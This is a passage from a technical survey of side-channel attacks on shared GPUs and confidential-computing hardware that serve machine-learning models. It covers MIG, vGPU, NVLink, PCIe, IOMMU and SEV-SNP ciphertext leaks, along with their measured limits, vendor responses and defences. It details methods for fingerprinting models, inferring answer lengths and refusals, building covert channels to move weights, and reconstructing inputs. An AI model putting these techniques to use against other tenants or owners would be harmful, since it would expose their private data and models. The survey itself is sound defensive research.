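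These results depend on the attacker knowing the exact task, the order of the requests and both possible instructions. The attack also raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. When the attacker left longer pauses between readings, the response time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

In two of the three sets of tests, the attacker and the victim took turns within one MIG instance. When Fu and colleagues ran the timing program in a neighbouring instance, it detected no activity. MIG therefore stops this leak, as long as the provider keeps customers in separate instances.

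### vGPU and the translations left behind

Virtual machines that share a GPU through vGPU take turns running on it, but each leaves traces that others can detect. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang studied these traces in the TLB, a small cache of recent address translations, on an NVIDIA A10, a common choice for vGPU services. The A10's last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries and serves the whole chip, and vGPU does not clear it between turns.

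Prime+Probe works on this TLB much as it does on a data cache. The attacker fills each set with eight of its own translations and, after the victim's turn, counts how many in each set were evicted.

The memory limit on virtual machines almost prevented the attack, though it was not meant as a defense. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, normally allocates memory in 2 MB pages, and each TLB entry then covers 32 MB. Filling all 256 × 8 entries would take 64 GB, but a virtual machine on an A10 usually gets 4 to 12 GB. The researchers found a way to obtain 64 KB pages. With these, each entry covers 1 MB, so filling the TLB takes only 2 GB.

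The victims were a computer game and a web browser. In *Counter-Strike 2*, the attacker could tell which of six hiding places another player was using, on each of four maps. In the browser test, the attacker identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites the victim was visiting.

Nobody has shown that the same method can identify a model. Picking a model from a list resembles picking a website from one, and a model that reads gigabytes of weights needs many address translations. But a program's turn on the GPU lasts long enough for it to access much of its memory, so two models might leave similar traces.

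NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug and told the researchers that its newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. Jin and colleagues suggest clearing the TLB after every turn, which would stop the attack on existing hardware. They expect this to be too slow for production use, because every program would have to look up its translations again in each turn.

### NVIDIA's claims for MIG

MIG should be much harder to attack, because it reserves hardware for each customer. NVIDIA's user guide, which Zhang and colleagues quote, describes "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" for each instance. In its A100 white paper, NVIDIA adds that one customer cannot affect another's work or scheduling. Gu, Levine and colleagues note in *Behind Bars* that NVIDIA also lists cache attacks as mitigated in its confidential-computing design for the H100, which can use MIG.

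If these claims held for every component, the argument for partitioning would apply to the whole memory system. Researchers have tested the claims by looking for components that the instances still share.

### The TLB that MIG did not divide

Zhang and colleagues examined the TLB because NVIDIA's descriptions of MIG did not mention it. They found three levels of TLB on the A30 and A100. The first two belong to particular groups of compute units, and MIG gives each large group to a single instance. The last level serves the whole chip. When they repeated their measurements inside a MIG instance, the last-level TLB was as large as before, and one instance could evict another's translations.

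They used this to build a covert channel between two instances. It carried up to 31.47 kilobits per second with an error rate of about 0.2%, and was almost as fast on an A100 rented from a commercial cloud.

An ordinary program leaks much less, because it rarely needs the last-level TLB. The second level has 2,048 entries, each of which can hold translations for sixteen 2 MB pages. Together they cover 64 GB (2,048 × 16 × 2 MB), and no MIG instance on these GPUs has more than 40 GB. Once a model is running, nearly all its translations therefore come from the second level, which other tenants cannot access.

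The exception is the start of a program, when the upper levels are still empty. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first 30 seconds of training a network in six machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. A classifier identified the framework from these recordings correctly every time, even when the researchers switched to a different network and different training data. The recordings therefore revealed the framework, not the model, although Gu and colleagues later described this work as identifying the victim's network.

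Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent no further news when the researchers published. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA now says it has dealt with the TLB leak on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

### Barriers that cross the partition

Gu and colleagues tested the divided L2 cache, the part of MIG that NVIDIA emphasises most. They filled every set in one instance's share of an H100's cache, ran many kinds of work in another instance, and checked whether any lines had been evicted. Across 1,000 repetitions, the other instance's reads, writes and kernel launches evicted none.

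They found one exception, which was that the GPU emptied the L2 cache of every instance whenever a GPU program ended and the system removed its context, the environment in which it had run. A neighbour could tell from this that some program had finished. Programs that serve models rarely start or stop, so the researchers think this would be hard to exploit.

A more useful leak came from memory barriers. A barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier memory operations finish before its later ones begin. For example, a program may write a result and then set a flag to mark it as ready. Without a barrier between the two writes, another part of the GPU might see the flag before the result. A barrier can apply to a small group of threads, the whole GPU, or the whole system.

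The wider barriers affect every MIG instance. The researchers first noticed this when they used NVIDIA's profiler, which counts hardware events, to watch a program that only counted upwards. The profiler recorded fewer than 1,000 barrier requests when the neighbouring instance was idle, but about 194,000 when that instance issued GPU-wide barriers from 512 threads.

Cloud customers usually cannot use the profiler on a secure system, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. They found that a particular kind of load from the L2 cache took about 0.7% longer while a neighbour was launching kernels. That is about 11 cycles on a load of some 1,600, whereas an eviction in the toy cache added 240. The attacker makes up for the weak signal by averaging thousands of loads made in parallel.

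The argument for partitioning covers only evictions, so this leak does not contradict it. A barrier appears to be a command that every part of the cache must carry out, whoever issued it, and doing so slightly delays other work.

Each kernel launch triggers barriers, so another tenant that times its own loads gets a rough record of when the model launches kernels. Answering one request with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a public language model with 1.3 billion weights, took about 19,000 launches.

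The attack on models also works on the H200, but not on the older A30 and A100, where kernel launches do not trigger these barriers.

### Naming the model and counting its tokens

Models differ in the timing patterns of their kernel launches. Gu and colleagues recorded 20 public language models from another instance of the same H100, making 300 three-second recordings of each model with varied prompts. A classifier trained on some of the recordings identified the model in the rest with an F1 score of 94.28%, whereas random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

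The recordings also show where prefill ends and decode begins. Prefill uses fewer, longer kernels and produces a weak signal, while decode launches many short kernels and produces a stronger one. The attacker can therefore time decode and work out the number of tokens.

For GPT-Neo 1.3B, answers of 30 to 32 tokens took about 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to decode, or roughly 0.06 seconds per token. This let the attacker determine the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens with 97.4% accuracy. The attacker could estimate prompt length only to within about 15 tokens, because the model processes the whole prompt at once, in a step called prefill. On Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was too short to measure well.

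The lengths of a prompt and its answer can hint at the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary. In a small test, Gu and colleagues found that the leak also depended on the wording. They ran 20 prompts with the same number of tokens on a mixture-of-experts model, and their classifier told the prompts apart with an F1 score of 99% because each one sent different amounts of work to the experts. The attacker had recorded all 20 prompts beforehand, so the test does not show that it could read a new one.

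The main results have similar limits. The classifier had to choose from 20 models, none with more than about 3 billion weights, and it would label a private model as the most similar public one. The researchers also made all the recordings on one machine.

The length attack would be harder against a busy service, because it assumes that the model handles one request at a time (a batch size of one). A server with many users usually processes several requests together. Their answers end at different times, so the attacker might see several lengths but would not know which prompt each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for small, lightly loaded services. This is plausible, since a large service needs more than a fraction of a GPU, but they give no figures on how customers use MIG.

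Gu and colleagues told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper GPUs. It said that Blackwell, the next generation, has stronger isolation that makes the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU, so it is unclear how much of the attack still works there.

### Page counters on the GH200

The GH200 joins a 72-core processor and a Hopper GPU in one module, so the GPU can read the processor's memory directly, though more slowly than its own. Hardware counters therefore track how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. After 256 accesses, the driver (the software that controls the GPU) moves the relevant page into GPU memory.

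*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all MIG instances share the same 256 counters. The counters form eight sets of 32, and a full set must discard one counter to make room for another. An attacker can exploit this in much the same way as they would exploit a cache.

1. The attacker reads one of its own pages 254 times and then waits.
2. If a neighbour uses enough memory that belongs to the same set, the hardware discards the attacker's counter.
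3. The attacker reads the page twice more.
4. If the page moves, the counter survived. If it stays where it is, the count had to start again, so the neighbour was active.

Two cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second this way, or 15,500 by using two sets at once. As a side channel, the counters let the attacker tell ten small test programs apart with about 94% accuracy, but the researchers had to modify those programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A model that fits in GPU memory would rarely affect the counters.

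The same study did identify language models, by measuring delays in the driver. A request to move the attacker's page may have to wait there behind other customers' work. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded these delays for the same 20 models that Gu and colleagues had used, and identified the model with an F1 score of about 94%.

They then trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another provider's, which ran different driver software. Accuracy fell to 72%, which is still far better than guessing but suggests that results from a single machine overstate how well an attack would work elsewhere.

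The attacker could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. This method relied on seeing the victim's program start and shut down around a single prompt. A server that keeps its model loaded between requests would probably not produce those signals.

In these tests, each customer had a separate MIG instance and container, but all shared one copy of the driver. vGPU would give each customer a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not support it on machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200. The driver results are therefore evidence about clouds that rent out MIG instances in containers, and may not apply to clouds that use full virtual machines. Separate drivers may not prevent all leaks either. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite *MIGraine* (2026), which found a leak through page faults between MIG instances even when each belonged to a different vGPU.

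NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It called the leaked information coarse and said that customers who distrust one another do not share NVLink, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The researchers replied that their attack works even when the victim and attacker do not share that connection, because contention in the driver is enough.

NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse, because the attack revealed names and lengths but no text or weights. Its point about NVLink does not explain why one MIG instance can discard another's counters. NVIDIA may mean that providers should not divide a GH200 between strangers. Following that advice would remove the risk, but the advice would imply that MIG is not enough to separate strangers on this machine.

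### Possible fixes

The most direct fix is to divide whatever the instances still share. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for the last-level TLB, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues recommend it for the page counters. Both changes need new hardware, so they would not help anyone renting current GPUs.

Zhang and colleagues also built a software defence for the TLB. A small program in a spare MIG instance watches for unusual activity and floods the TLB with its own translations when it detects an attack. The defence disrupted the covert channel without slowing another customer's training run, but it takes up an instance that the provider could otherwise rent out.

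Gu and colleagues suggest hiding a model's kernel launches among extra barriers. The model's owner would rent a second instance and issue barriers from it at random, because issuing them from inside the model's own program would slow it down badly.

The researchers did not test this defence, but their other measurements give some idea of how much noise it would need. One neighbour launching 3,000 kernels a second cut the capacity of their covert channel from 1.57 to 0.97 kilobits per second, and two cut it to 0.77, so ordinary background work is not enough to hide the signal. Deliberate barriers slowed ordinary loads by up to 3.2%, compared with 0.6% for kernel launches, so they might hide a model's activity much better.

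Another suggestion is to merge a model's many short kernels into a few long ones, which would leave the attacker fewer launches to detect. This takes a lot of engineering, especially when a model depends on closed libraries that use short kernels.

Some serving software already runs a model's experts in combined kernels. Fu and colleagues examined one such version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and found the same pattern of 216 kernel launches in all 360 decode steps they recorded. A constant pattern should hide which experts the model chose, but not necessarily the length of an answer, because an attacker who could recognise the pattern could count how often it repeated.

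A customer can avoid the TLB, barrier and counter leaks by renting a whole GPU. This costs more, and much of the GPU may sit idle if the model is small.

### How many bits leak

Identifying one of 20 equally likely models takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. The classifier in *Behind Bars* made some mistakes, so each recording gave the attacker less than that, about 3.8 bits if the errors were spread evenly. Learning the exact length of an answer between 30 and 100 tokens long gives up to 6.1 bits, and learning the approval setting in *PolicySniff* gives one bit.

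GPT-Neo's 1.3 billion weights, at 16 bits each, total about 21 billion bits. The next table shows how long the covert channels would take to send them at top speed, with a 14-billion-weight model for comparison. The times don't include resending data because of errors.

| Covert channel between MIG instances | Top speed, kilobits per second | 1.3 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
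| Barriers on the H100 | 1.57 | 153 days | 4.5 years |
| Page counters on the GH200, two sets | 15.5 | 16 days | 167 days |
| Last-level TLB on the A30 | 31.47 | Under 8 days | 82 days |

Eight days is short enough to worry a model's owner, but all these times assume a cooperating sender. Someone would first have to plant a program that could read the weights inside the victim's instance. Zhang and colleagues imagine a malicious machine-learning framework doing this. Such a program could usually send the weights over the network much faster, so the covert channel matters mainly when the owner has blocked the network or monitors it closely.

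None of these studies recovered any weights without the victim's cooperation. An ordinary model doesn't transmit its weights, and the timing of its kernel launches depends mostly on its architecture, its software and the length of the text. An attacker who recorded that timing for years would mostly learn the same few facts again.

A few bits can still be enough to identify a public model, and an attacker who knows its name can download the weights. All 20 models in the fingerprinting tests are available to download.

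## Laboratory attacks between tenants on separate GPUs

A customer who rents a whole GPU avoids the leaks between MIG instances. But one server often holds four or eight GPUs, and a provider can rent each to a different customer. Those customers still share other parts of the server.

Researchers have found leaks in NVLink, PCIe and the host memory system. NVLink is a fast connection that some servers use to join their GPUs, so that several can work on one large model. PCIe is the standard connection for network cards, disks and other devices, and it also connects every GPU in an ordinary server to the processor. The GPUs reach the host memory through PCIe, and a memory controller handles the reads and writes of the processor and all the GPUs attached to it.

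### Prime+Probe from another GPU

Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, used Prime+Probe on a GPU that the attacker's program was not running on. Their machine was a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs joined by NVLink. A program on one GPU can reserve memory on another and read it over the link. The researchers found that the data then goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that holds the memory, not the GPU that reads it, so an attacker on GPU 1 can fill the L2 cache of GPU 0. Later reads took about 630 cycles if the data was still in the cache and 950 if another program had evicted it.

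With this method the attacker could tell six small test programs apart 99.91% of the time. Dutta and colleagues also trained a simple neural network with 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons in its single hidden layer. The average number of cache misses rose with each increase in size, from 5,653 to 10,197, so the attacker could infer the size from the misses. This leaks very little of the architecture, only one number with four possible values, and the machine was otherwise quiet. They don't say how often one recording would give the right size.

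Their covert channel was much more impressive, carrying 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% errors, about a thousand times the speed of the TLB channel between MIG instances. At that speed, a malicious program planted next to a 14-billion-weight model could send out all 28 GB of weights in about two hours.

The attack needs no administrator rights, but it needs peer-to-peer access, which lets the attacker reserve memory on the victim's GPU. A customer whose virtual machine contains only one GPU normally can't do that. The attack is more of a threat on a research cluster or company server where every user can see all the GPUs. MIG would not have helped there, because NVIDIA did not support it on multi-GPU systems at the time.

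Programs can also slow each other down by sending data over the same link, even if they share no cache. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) used these delays to build a covert channel of 45.5 kilobits per second and to recognise applications, again without special permissions. *NVBleed* (2025), which shares several authors with *Spy in the GPU-box*, found that the link's performance counters also leaked information about how GPUs were communicating. The leakage was visible even from a different virtual machine, so it is more relevant to clouds than an attack that needs memory on the victim's GPU. An operator can restrict the counters to administrators, but this does not remove the delays.

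The remedy for both kinds of attack is to stop tenants from sharing links. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes a feature that assigns each link to one tenant and separates the data paths of different partitions. NVIDIA calls this "one piece of the puzzle" because it does not isolate other networks or storage.

### Congestion on PCIe

Processors have few PCIe connections, so server makers often attach several devices to one connection through a switch. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could use a network card to detect what a GPU on the same switch was doing. The card supported RDMA, which lets another machine read the server's memory without involving the server's processor. The attacker used that other machine to read the same four bytes repeatedly. Each read took about 1.3 microseconds when the PCIe connection was quiet and 9.6 when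 the processor and GPU were exchanging a large array.

The researchers recorded these delays while the GPU trained ten different models, and a classifier identified the correct model every time. The models varied widely, from logistic regression to the image-recognition network Inception-v3. The researchers also tried to recover a model's layers but failed because they could not tell where one layer ended and the next began.

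Tan and colleagues did not try the attack on models in a public cloud, because they couldn't find one that rented out virtual machines with the right RDMA connection. Serving would probably also be harder to recognise than training, because a model that fits in the GPU's memory only has to load its weights once. After that, little more than prompts and answers has to cross PCIe.

### Timing reads of host memory

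The attack by Song and colleagues, from November 2026, works without NVLink or a shared PCIe switch. The attacker reserves host memory and runs a small program on its own GPU to read through that memory. Each read gives the location of the next, so the reads can't overlap. The program times them with the GPU's clock. When a neighbour's GPU writes to host memory, the attacker's reads can take longer.

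The delay depends mainly on how many different memory pages the neighbour uses, rather than on how much data it writes per second, because of the way a GPU reaches host memory. A circuit called the IOMMU translates the addresses the GPU uses into physical ones and blocks access to memory that the GPU has no permission to use. The IOMMU caches translations in its own TLB. If a translation isn't there, the IOMMU has to look it up in a series of tables in host memory.

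If a GPU writes 4 GB per second and each page holds 4 KB, it moves to a new page about a million times a second. If it keeps reusing the same 4 MB, it needs only about a thousand translations, which may all stay in the TLB. If it works through 256 MB, it needs about 65,000, and the IOMMU might have to look up almost every page in the tables. The GPU writes the same amount of data in both cases, but in the second the memory controller must also handle up to a million table lookups a second, which compete with the attacker's reads.

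The measurements fit this account. When the victim transferred data at 4 GB per second, the attacker's reads stayed close to their idle speed if the victim reused a small region, but took about 80 nanoseconds longer if it used a large one. The delay grew with the size of the region and levelled off beyond roughly 24 MB. The transfer rate also affected the delay for large regions, but none of the rates tested produced a measurable signal for the smallest regions.

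### Two controls

To test the explanation, Song and colleagues switched the IOMMU's address translation off and on again on a workstation with two GPUs. With translation on, a victim using a large region delayed the attacker's reads by 70 to 79 nanoseconds. The delay disappeared when they switched translation off and returned, at 70 nanoseconds, when they switched it back on. This shows that the delay depends on the IOMMU, but it doesn't quite prove that the table lookups cause it. Switching off translation may change other things, such as which physical addresses the GPU uses, and they did not observe the lookups directly.

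The other control used a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller. The attacker's reads normally took 845 nanoseconds. A victim using the same controller added 336 nanoseconds, and a victim using the other controller added 0.3. The pattern reversed when the researchers moved the attacker to the other controller, so the 0.3-nanosecond result was not due to an inactive victim.

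This is strong evidence that the two GPUs interfere at the memory controller. The evidence for the table lookups is weaker because it comes only from the workstation. The researchers got their best results against language models on the two-processor server, but they did not administer that machine and couldn't switch off translation there.

### What the delays reveal about a language model

The successful attacks targeted models that kept part of their data in host memory. This practice, called offloading, lets a model run on a GPU too small to hold it. While such a model produces an answer, it keeps writing intermediate results to host memory, which slows the attacker's reads until the model finishes. The attacker times the slowdown and converts it into a number of tokens, using measurements from an earlier run of the same model.

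Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.998 with the true lengths, and the main result was 0.99. A rank correlation of 1 means that the attacker ordered all the answers correctly by length, though the estimated lengths may still be wrong. The researchers set the length of each answer in these tests. When they instead let a model decide when to stop, up to 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On most models, the attack sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a crude measure of how busy the GPU was.

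The attacker can use the same timing to guess whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy on refusals and on answers. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Result for refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.955 in one run |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 0.82 and 0.65, with a third run unusable |
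| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | No better than guessing in one run, with two unusable |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | No signal, because it answered forbidden requests at full length |

The 0.955 thus comes from the smallest model and a set of 44 prompts. The larger models give a less alarming picture.

The leaked information concerns how someone uses a model. The attack did not recover any model's architecture or weights, and the weights are an especially unlikely target because only writes from the GPU to host memory produced the strong signal. Transfers from host memory to the GPU changed the attacker's read times by less than 3 nanoseconds, however large the region. One offloaded model pulled in about 8 GB of weights per second and wrote back about 1 GB of other data, and the researchers attribute the leak to the writes. Even in a controlled test, the attacker identified which of five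 region sizes a program was using only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Where the attack failed

The attack worked from start to finish in six of nine new runs of the three larger models. In the other three, the attacker's program could not separate the requests, either because the normal read time had drifted or because the program split single answers into fragments. The 0.99 correlation applies only to runs in which the program separated the requests. With only nine runs, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

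The attacker also needs requests to arrive one at a time, a couple of seconds apart, which would be rare on a popular service. Requests a second or less apart merged, and when the model handled two at once, the program found only two periods of activity in sixty requests. The attack on lengths and refusals also failed unless the host memory had other work. An attacker can create that extra load, but doing so takes resources.

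The most important negative result came from a production serving stack. Song and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights on vLLM with LMCache, which moves the model's KV cache to host memory. They tried four configurations intended to provoke a leak, including one that handled 48 requests at once and wrote up to 8.47 GB per second. In all four, the attacker did no better than chance at telling whether the model was active.

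The likely reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and writes nothing in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the attacker could usually detect a continuous stream of 50 GB per second, but hardly ever detected the same stream when it was split into bursts. Splitting the stream also lowered its average rate to 8 GB per second, so this test doesn't show whether the gaps or the lower average hid the traffic. SGLang, another serving program, did leak when it kept weights in host memory and steadily wrote about 6 GB per second, but that test ran on a different machine.

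The researchers suggest that traffic averaging less than about 2 GB per second is safe. That threshold can't be general, because on their workstation they detected a small model that wrote less than 1 GB per second.

The researchers also didn't test the attack between virtual machines, which the large cloud providers use to separate customers. The attack worked between processes, containers and user accounts. Virtual machines don't by themselves divide a memory controller, so they might not stop it, but this would need to be tested.

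### Separate controllers and constant footprints

A provider could prevent the interference by placing customers who distrust one another on separate memory controllers. In the two-processor test, this separation reduced the victim's effect from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. On a second server, it reduced the attacker's ability to detect the victim to roughly chance. Microsoft's Marghera prototype applies the same principle with private memory channels. However, this defence limits how many customers fit on a machine. The two-processor server had six GPUs, but dividing it as the researchers did would separate only two groups of customers.

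The victim can also defend itself by always using the same amount of host memory. Song and colleagues tested this with an artificial program that used either a small or a large region of that memory. Without protection, an attacker told the two apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When the program padded its use to 64 MB, an attacker who retrained on the defended program's traffic reached 0.70. At 256 MB, accuracy fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

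The padding takes up memory bandwidth, and the researchers did not measure how much it would slow a real model. They also did not test the padding against the attack on answer lengths. That attack depends on when activity starts and stops, so a model's owner would presumably have to keep the padding running between requests too.

Switching off the IOMMU would remove the signal on the workstation, but it would also let one customer's GPU access another's memory. A customer who can't choose a memory controller can avoid the problem by keeping the whole model in GPU memory or by renting a dedicated host.

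## Confidential computing: what encrypted memory hides and what still leaks

A dedicated host keeps other customers off the machine but doesn't stop the provider from reading its memory. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which cloud companies sell as confidential computing, are meant to prevent that. A model's owner might use one to hide the weights from the provider, or to assure users that the provider can't read their prompts.

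### Encryption and attestation

In a TEE, a circuit between the processor and main memory encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on its way back, using a key that the host's software can't obtain. A hypervisor that copies the customer's memory gets only encrypted bytes. Data inside the processor, including its caches, is unencrypted, so memory encryption doesn't change which cache sets a program fills.

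TEEs also provide attestation, which is signed evidence of what is running. A model's owner could use it as follows.

1. The owner uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and computes a hash of the software in it, a short code that changes if the software does.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified.
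4. The owner checks the hash and the signature, and sends the key for the weights only if both are right.

This establishes which software started, and that it started on genuine hardware. It doesn't reveal who else is using the last-level cache.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program. SEV-SNP also stops the hypervisor from overwriting the customer's encrypted data. All three are designed to give stronger protection than AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, which prevents most of the hypervisor from accessing customers' memory but is itself the provider's software. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends protection from the processor to the GPU.

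### What the vendors promise

AMD promises that the operator can't read a customer's memory, but the promise largely excludes side channels. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) discusses a research toolkit of the same name that records side channels on SEV-SNP machines from the position of a malicious hypervisor. The bulletin calls the techniques "already known, documented, and out of scope behaviors".

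AMD gives the same answer in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*. Server processors let the hypervisor reserve cache space and memory bandwidth for particular programs, and researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor can use these controls to spy on a protected virtual machine. Cache partitioning, which helps protect against other tenants on the same server, can therefore leak information when the operator is the attacker.

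To address leaks through power readings, AMD offers a setting that restricts the hypervisor's access to them. NVIDIA claims to have mitigated cache attacks, which is more than AMD promises.

AMD's general advice is to use constant-time algorithms, which run the same instructions and access the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. An ordinary neural network layer nearly does this already. However, constant-time code gives much less protection if an attacker can learn something about the values a program writes.

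### Equal values, equal ciphertext

A careful system for encrypting messages mixes in a fresh number each time, so that the same message never looks the same twice. Doing this for a large memory takes extra space and time, so today's TEEs use a cheaper scheme. To store the value *v* at address *a*, the processor computes a mask *m* = *T*(*a*) from the address and writes

*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*,

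where *P* is the cipher with its secret key and ⊕ flips each bit of one string where the other has a 1. Because of the mask, the same value looks different at different addresses. But the mask and the key stay the same over time, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can read the ciphertext can tell whether a write changed anything, without decrypting it.

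Neural networks write many repeated values because of their activation functions. ReLU, a common one, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a layer with four neurons receives the input (2, 1) and writes its results to memory that initially holds only zeros.

| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Value written | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −3 | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
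| B | 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | Changed |
| C | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| D | 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | Changed |

The host can observe only the last column. If it also knows the input, it learns that neuron A's weights satisfy 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0, which rules out half of all possible weight pairs. Each comparison leaks at most one bit, and that bit depends on both the weights and the input.

AMD acknowledges in its developer guidance that a malicious hypervisor may be able to deduce something about a customer's data by watching how the ciphertext changes. The first such attack, CIPHERLEAKS, targeted constant-time encryption software, and AMD issued a bulletin about it in 2021. A cryptographic key is an easy target because each of its bits may directly decide whether a value changes. A network's weights affect the ciphertext only through intermediate results, and many weights have no visible effect on it.

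### An imitation built from encrypted writes

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) got around this by not trying to recover the exact weights. They trained a network that takes a record of which memory writes changed the ciphertext during one run of the victim model, and produces a full set of weights for a small substitute model. The network learned from the attacker's own models, each trained to tell two kinds of image apart. They then tested it on victims that handled kinds of image it had never seen.

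The attacker controls the host and can read the address and ciphertext of each memory write. The attacker also knows what type of input the victim model takes and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. The attacker does not need to query the model or know its architecture.

| Victim's task | Random guessing | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | 50% | 94–98% | 84–97% |
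| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 50% | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| Small photographs, 2 classes | 50% | 90–95% | 77–88% |
| Larger photographs, 10 classes (ResNet) | 10% | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 substitutes voting | 10% | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The attack produces a working imitation of the victim model rather than its actual weights, although the paper's title refers to stealing weights. An attacker can improve the imitation by starting from the generated weights and querying the victim. The attacker can then match the victim's accuracy with about 15% as many queries as the victim had training images, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

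These targets are far simpler than a language model, and most of the records did not come from AMD hardware. The tool that tracks single writes did not run with current SEV-SNP firmware, so Yuan and colleagues imitated it with Intel Pin, a program for monitoring other programs. The two tools produced identical records on the programs that both supported. Yuan and colleagues used CipherLeak, an existing attack tool, on the large vision transformers, but in those tests the TEE held only the attention layers and the rest of the model was public.

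It is also hard to tell how much of the substitute's performance comes from the victim's weights. Each record depends on the victim's input as well, and yields a classifier for that input's class, so some of the performance might come from the input image. Running the attack on an untrained victim would help to separate the two influences.

### Recovering the pictures themselves

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CIPHERSTEAL*, recovered a model's input images and videos from the same kind of record. Their attacker first sends the victim some images and records how the ciphertext changes, then trains one network to turn such records into rough pictures and uses a generative model to fill in the missing detail.

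A generative model can invent detail, so a convincing picture is weak evidence that the original was recovered. The more useful test compares the recovered picture with 100 real pictures of the same class, one of which is the original. Random guessing would pick the original 1% of the time. The table gives results for users' inputs to models running in PyTorch.

| Input | Imitated records of single writes | CipherLeak's records |
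|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 69.3% | 38.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 63.9% | 26.1% |
| Faces | 70.1% | 49.3% |

The two columns differ in the victim model as well as the tool, and the second used larger transformer models. CipherLeak also records much less, because it logs only the last write to each memory page. Even so, the host learned something private, since it could pick the right face out of 100 about half the time without any other photographs of the same people.

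In the simulated records, the results depended heavily on the software. For digits, the attack recovered the original from a model compiled with Glow 98.3% of the time. The attack still worked after the owner fine-tuned the victim model, but not after the owner replaced it with a different network.

Neither of these studies attacked a language model. Yuan and colleagues argue that video is technically harder to recover than text, but they didn't test text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says that nobody has systematically studied how a transformer's attention or KV cache leaks inside a TEE. If the arithmetic runs on a separate GPU, its intermediate results mostly stay in the GPU's memory, out of reach of these attacks, but prompts and answers still pass through the CPU's memory.

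### Whether the vendors have closed the route

AMD has partly closed this leak with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 processors that AMD says addresses the hypervisor's view of the ciphertext. The earlier generations listed in the bulletin don't have it, so a customer has to know which processor the cloud machine uses and whether the feature is on. Intel TDX also uses deterministic encryption, but according to Yuan and colleagues it returns zeros when outside software reads protected memory.

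Customers on older AMD machines can change their software to add a little random noise to intermediate results, or to fill unused memory with random values instead of zeros, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. In the four-neuron example, random starting values would make the first zero that neuron A writes look like any other change. The program would need fresh random values before each run, though, or a second zero would match the first. The researchers did not measure the overhead of either change.

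Attacks on older processors have become more flexible. Early attacks could compare ciphertexts only at one fixed address. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the hypervisor's commands for moving protected pages to compare values from different addresses. *Heracles* (2025) also exploited the deterministic re-encryption of moved pages. Both methods depend on readable ciphertext, so hiding it should stop them.

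Encrypting memory does not stop leaks through timing. *Cohere+Reload* measures delays that occur when AMD hardware keeps encrypted and decrypted copies of the same cache line consistent. It can locate a protected machine's memory accesses to within a 2 KB block, and sometimes to within 256 bytes. A language model's embedding table might use 8 KB for each token, so a 2 KB block could be fine enough to tell tokens apart. The paper's abstract mentions two synthetic and two real-world attacks, and a language model would be an obvious next target to test.

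Physical attacks get around both AMD's and Intel's measures. TEE.fail (2025), for instance, reads traffic with a device inserted between the processor and its memory. These attacks need someone at the machine, so they are not remote inference. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places an attack that requires physical access outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

### Two attacks that recovered real weights

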